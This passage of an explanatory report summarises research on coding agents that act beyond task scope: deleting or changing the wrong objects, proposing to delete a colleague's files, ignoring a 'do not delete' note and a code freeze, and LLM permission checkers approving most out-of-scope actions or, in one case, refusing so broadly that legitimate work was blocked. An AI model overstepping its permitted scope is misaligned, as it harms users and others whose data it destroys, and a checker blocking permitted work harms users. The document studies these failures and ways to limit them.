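Ji and colleagues recorded a wrong target when the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and excess scope when it did something broader or more destructive than the task required. An agent could exceed the scope even when it changed the right object. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended without either error. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and shows how the percentages changed from the clearest wording to the vaguest and from the contained setting to the shared one.

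| What varied | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision about the target | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Clarity about the action | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Contained or shared system | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

Leaving the target vague was by far the worst omission. Wrong-target actions rose from about 7% of all runs with the clearest targets to about 45% with the vaguest, including runs in which the agent did nothing. This happened even though vague targets made agents a little more cautious: they acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets and 70.9% with the clearest. Even when the target was named precisely, nearly a third of the actions went further than the task required.

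The agents barely responded to how much damage a mistake could do, acting in 65.5% of runs in the contained setting and 64.0% in the shared one. Ji and colleagues suggest that when a target is vague, an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a dangerous setting doesn't suggest such a definite question. Agents asked more often as targets became vaguer, but how often depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own software as in another program, perhaps because OpenAI's software provides a tool for asking questions.

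Agents also exceeded their scope more often when a task involved shared controls, where one change can affect everything that depends on them. In tasks that involved a single object, such as a branch or a stored file, agents exceeded their scope in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of work. In the two types of work that involved shared controls, such as the routing of visitors or the rules for keeping old data, they did so in 60% and 77% of runs.

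Overall, the five combinations of software and model overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. These figures are not estimates of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because most of the wordings were deliberately vague, the models were mostly small, and nobody was there to confirm anything. They do show where a user's effort is most useful, and Ji and colleagues say that naming the exact target is the easiest precaution a user can take.

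### Stating the scope in full

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tried a more thorough remedy on newer models. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max on 128 tasks, which were to cancel jobs, restart services, clear out stored files and delete branches. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files connected with a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files.

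With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes, including 13 by Claude Code, 54 by Codex and 24 by Qwen Code. The agents proposed at least one out-of-scope action in about 111 runs, based on the study's percentages. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. For the experiment files, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only those in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the login software. When the three agents ran all the tasks again, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

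The agents also did the work better when they were told what to leave alone. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks unfinished after trying to write to memory files it was not allowed to change. The overall improvement makes sense because an instruction about what to leave alone is part of what the user wants.

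No out-of-scope proposals appeared in 384 attempts, but if the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. An agent given a thousand tasks like these could therefore make several such proposals. The tasks were also of only four kinds, all from one benchmark whose designers had deliberately left the scope ambiguous.

Yang and colleagues also studied automatic permission checks. Ji and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude Code's users approve 93% of the requests it shows them. Several products now let a second model decide instead, partly to interrupt people less often. With the original requests, the checkers in the three products approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions. Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it reduced wrong approvals only because the stronger model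 refused to answer, which the product treats as a "no", so it also blocked many legitimate actions.

The checkers lacked information rather than ability. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Once the researchers added the scope statements, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

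### Who would write the statement?

Yang and colleagues wrote their scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were correct and contained every rule the agent needed. Few users could write statements this accurate and complete. The researchers note that they did not test incomplete or mistaken statements, or ways of getting such rules from people. Their result shows what agents do when somebody has already solved the specification gap for this kind of limit.

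Eight statements were enough for all 128 tasks because most of the limits came from the same few distinctions, which is a reason for some optimism. A company that already records who owns each file and which environment it belongs to could write such rules once and attach them to every request. If a person has no rules yet, an agent could ask about the three categories. For example, it could ask the recipe site's owner whether it may work on the live site or only on a test copy, whose material it may change, and which parts of the site the task concerns.

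But someone who answers all three questions may still leave out a limit that seems too obvious to mention. For example, the owner may never have considered that a website builder could delete her photographs. An incomplete statement of limits might even be worse than none if the agent assumes that anything the statement doesn't exclude is permitted.

### Respecting a limit or matching its wording?

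How much an omission from a scope statement matters depends on why the agents obeyed the statement. They may be trying to respect what the user wants, and overstep mainly when they lack information. In that case, they would treat the statement as evidence of the user's wishes and be careful with similar things it leaves out. Or they may just compare each action with the statement's wording. They would then behave just as well when the statement is complete, but the user would have no protection where it has gaps.

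Qu and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They argue that when the prompt spells out the scope, an agent matches the text instead of working out its limits. They therefore regard a test with stated limits as a poor measure of judgement. Their paired scenarios don't prove that the agent is matching text, however, since a conscientious person would also make fewer mistakes after hearing the rules.

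The experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some support to the first interpretation. Their statements described the permitted items instead of listing them, so the agents had to do more than recognise a phrase: they had to find out which files belonged to Alex and apply the rule correctly. But the experiment doesn't show that the agents would have spared a colleague's file under a rule that mentioned only the environment.

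Some of the other evidence fits neither interpretation well. An agent that was matching words should have obeyed the note that said "do not delete" and the freeze at Replit, and so should one that cared about the user's wishes. In these cases the limit was available, but the agent did not act on it. It may have overlooked the limit among other text, or lost track of it during a long session, as happens with goal drift.

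The agents studied by Ji and colleagues were no more hesitant when an action was dangerous, which counts against the idea that agents weigh what the user would mind. An assistant who cared about that and was unsure which database to clear would surely hesitate more if one of them was live. Ji and colleagues tested smaller and older models than Yang and colleagues did, so newer agents may behave differently.

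An experiment could test whether an agent respects the user's wishes or only matches the wording of a scope statement by leaving one limit out of the statement. If the statement restricts the agent to the development environment and to Alex's files but doesn't specify the part of the software, an agent that respects the user's wishes should ask before deleting files from a project not mentioned in the request, while one that matches the wording would delete them. Rephrasing the same limit in unfamiliar language, or putting it in the project's notes instead of the request, would also help show how much the agent's behavior depends on the wording. Until someone runs such tests, it is safer to rely on a scope statement only for the limits it contains.

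### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published general guidance on limits that users don't state. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists ways to reduce harm from an assistant's mistakes, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent, puts more weight on what the user would want, including their unstated standards.

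Both approaches would protect the passwords in the untidy folder. OpenAI's guidance on side effects gives an agent a reason not to destroy the only copy of something. On Anthropic's account, nobody who asks for a tidy folder wants to lose access to their own systems. The two might differ over a harmless change that the person would dislike, such as moving a cook's recipes into another category to make the site look neater. OpenAI's guidance might allow this because the side effects are small and easy to reverse, but Anthropic's background standard about leaving other people's work alone would still apply.

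The line between a detail and a limit is harder to draw. An agent may reasonably decide for itself which experiment files are old, but it should not decide whose files it may delete. The request in the study by Yang and colleagues left both open in one sentence, and an agent that had learned to fill in details could easily decide both for itself.

The models have not always followed this guidance. In tests by Ji and colleagues, neither of two models was much more careful when a mistake would spread than when it would stay contained. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini, running in OpenAI's own software, acted in 48.8% of runs when a mistake would spread and 47.4% when it would stay contained. For Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the figures were 46.8% and 50.0%.

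### A separate scope for each subtask

A person who has split a task can give each part its own limits. Suppose the recipe site's owner wants to let cooks close their accounts, and the agent has divided the work into three subtasks.

| Subtask | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the deletion feature | The site's code | Code files in the accounts folder |
| Test the feature | The test copy of the site | Test accounts that the agent created |
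| Clear out leftover images | The image folder and the list of recipes | Images that no recipe has used for a month |

Let $A_i$ be the things the agent may change during subtask $i$, and let $T(op)$ be the things an action would change. The agent may take the action only if

$$T(op) \subseteq A_i$$

A single permission for the whole project would instead be $A_1 \cup A_2 \cup A_3$. If the disk fills up during testing, the single permission lets the agent delete unused images to make room, because clearing out images is part of the project. With separate permissions, the agent has to report the problem or wait for the third subtask. A narrow scope therefore makes an agent stop when it meets an unexpected obstacle, as at PocketOS. Both arrangements keep the tests away from the live site, and both protect the family photographs as long as the photographs are in a different folder.

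The owner, or whoever runs the site for her, can enforce some of these limits without relying on the agent's obedience, for example by giving it a password that works only on the test copy. Ji and colleagues recommend such controls outside the model, which hold even if the model makes a mistake. The rule about unused images is harder to enforce because somebody must look up which recipes use each image. The permission checkers had a similar problem with commands to cancel a job, which contained only the job's number. Even with the scope stated, they missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see what the agent had looked up, and 4% when they could.

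The separate scopes in the table limit what the agent changes, but not what its code will do after the site goes live. For example, the agent could write a feature that erases every comment under a departing cook's recipes, including those written by other people. If it changed only files in the accounts folder and tested the feature only on accounts it had created, every action would be within scope. To catch this, somebody has to check what the feature does as well as where the agent worked.

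A rule can also permit something the owner would never have agreed to. If she uploaded pictures last spring for a cookbook page she hasn't written yet, the rule lets the agent delete them all because no recipe uses them. She approved the rule without remembering the pictures. It would be safer to have the agent move unused images to a holding folder instead, where she could recover them.

Changing a shared setting can affect the whole site even when the change is within a subtask's scope. For example, the accounts folder might contain a file that also determines how long the site keeps its backups, and the first subtask would allow an agent to change that file. A list of permitted targets works best for separate objects, such as images and test accounts. For anything that other parts of the site depend on, the owner needs a rule about the effects of a change, or a chance to approve it first.

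Separate limits on each subtask also don't prevent steps that are harmful only in combination. For example, one subtask might export cooks' email addresses to a file, and another might publish the folder that contains it. Preventing this requires a rule for the whole project, such as keeping email addresses off every public page.
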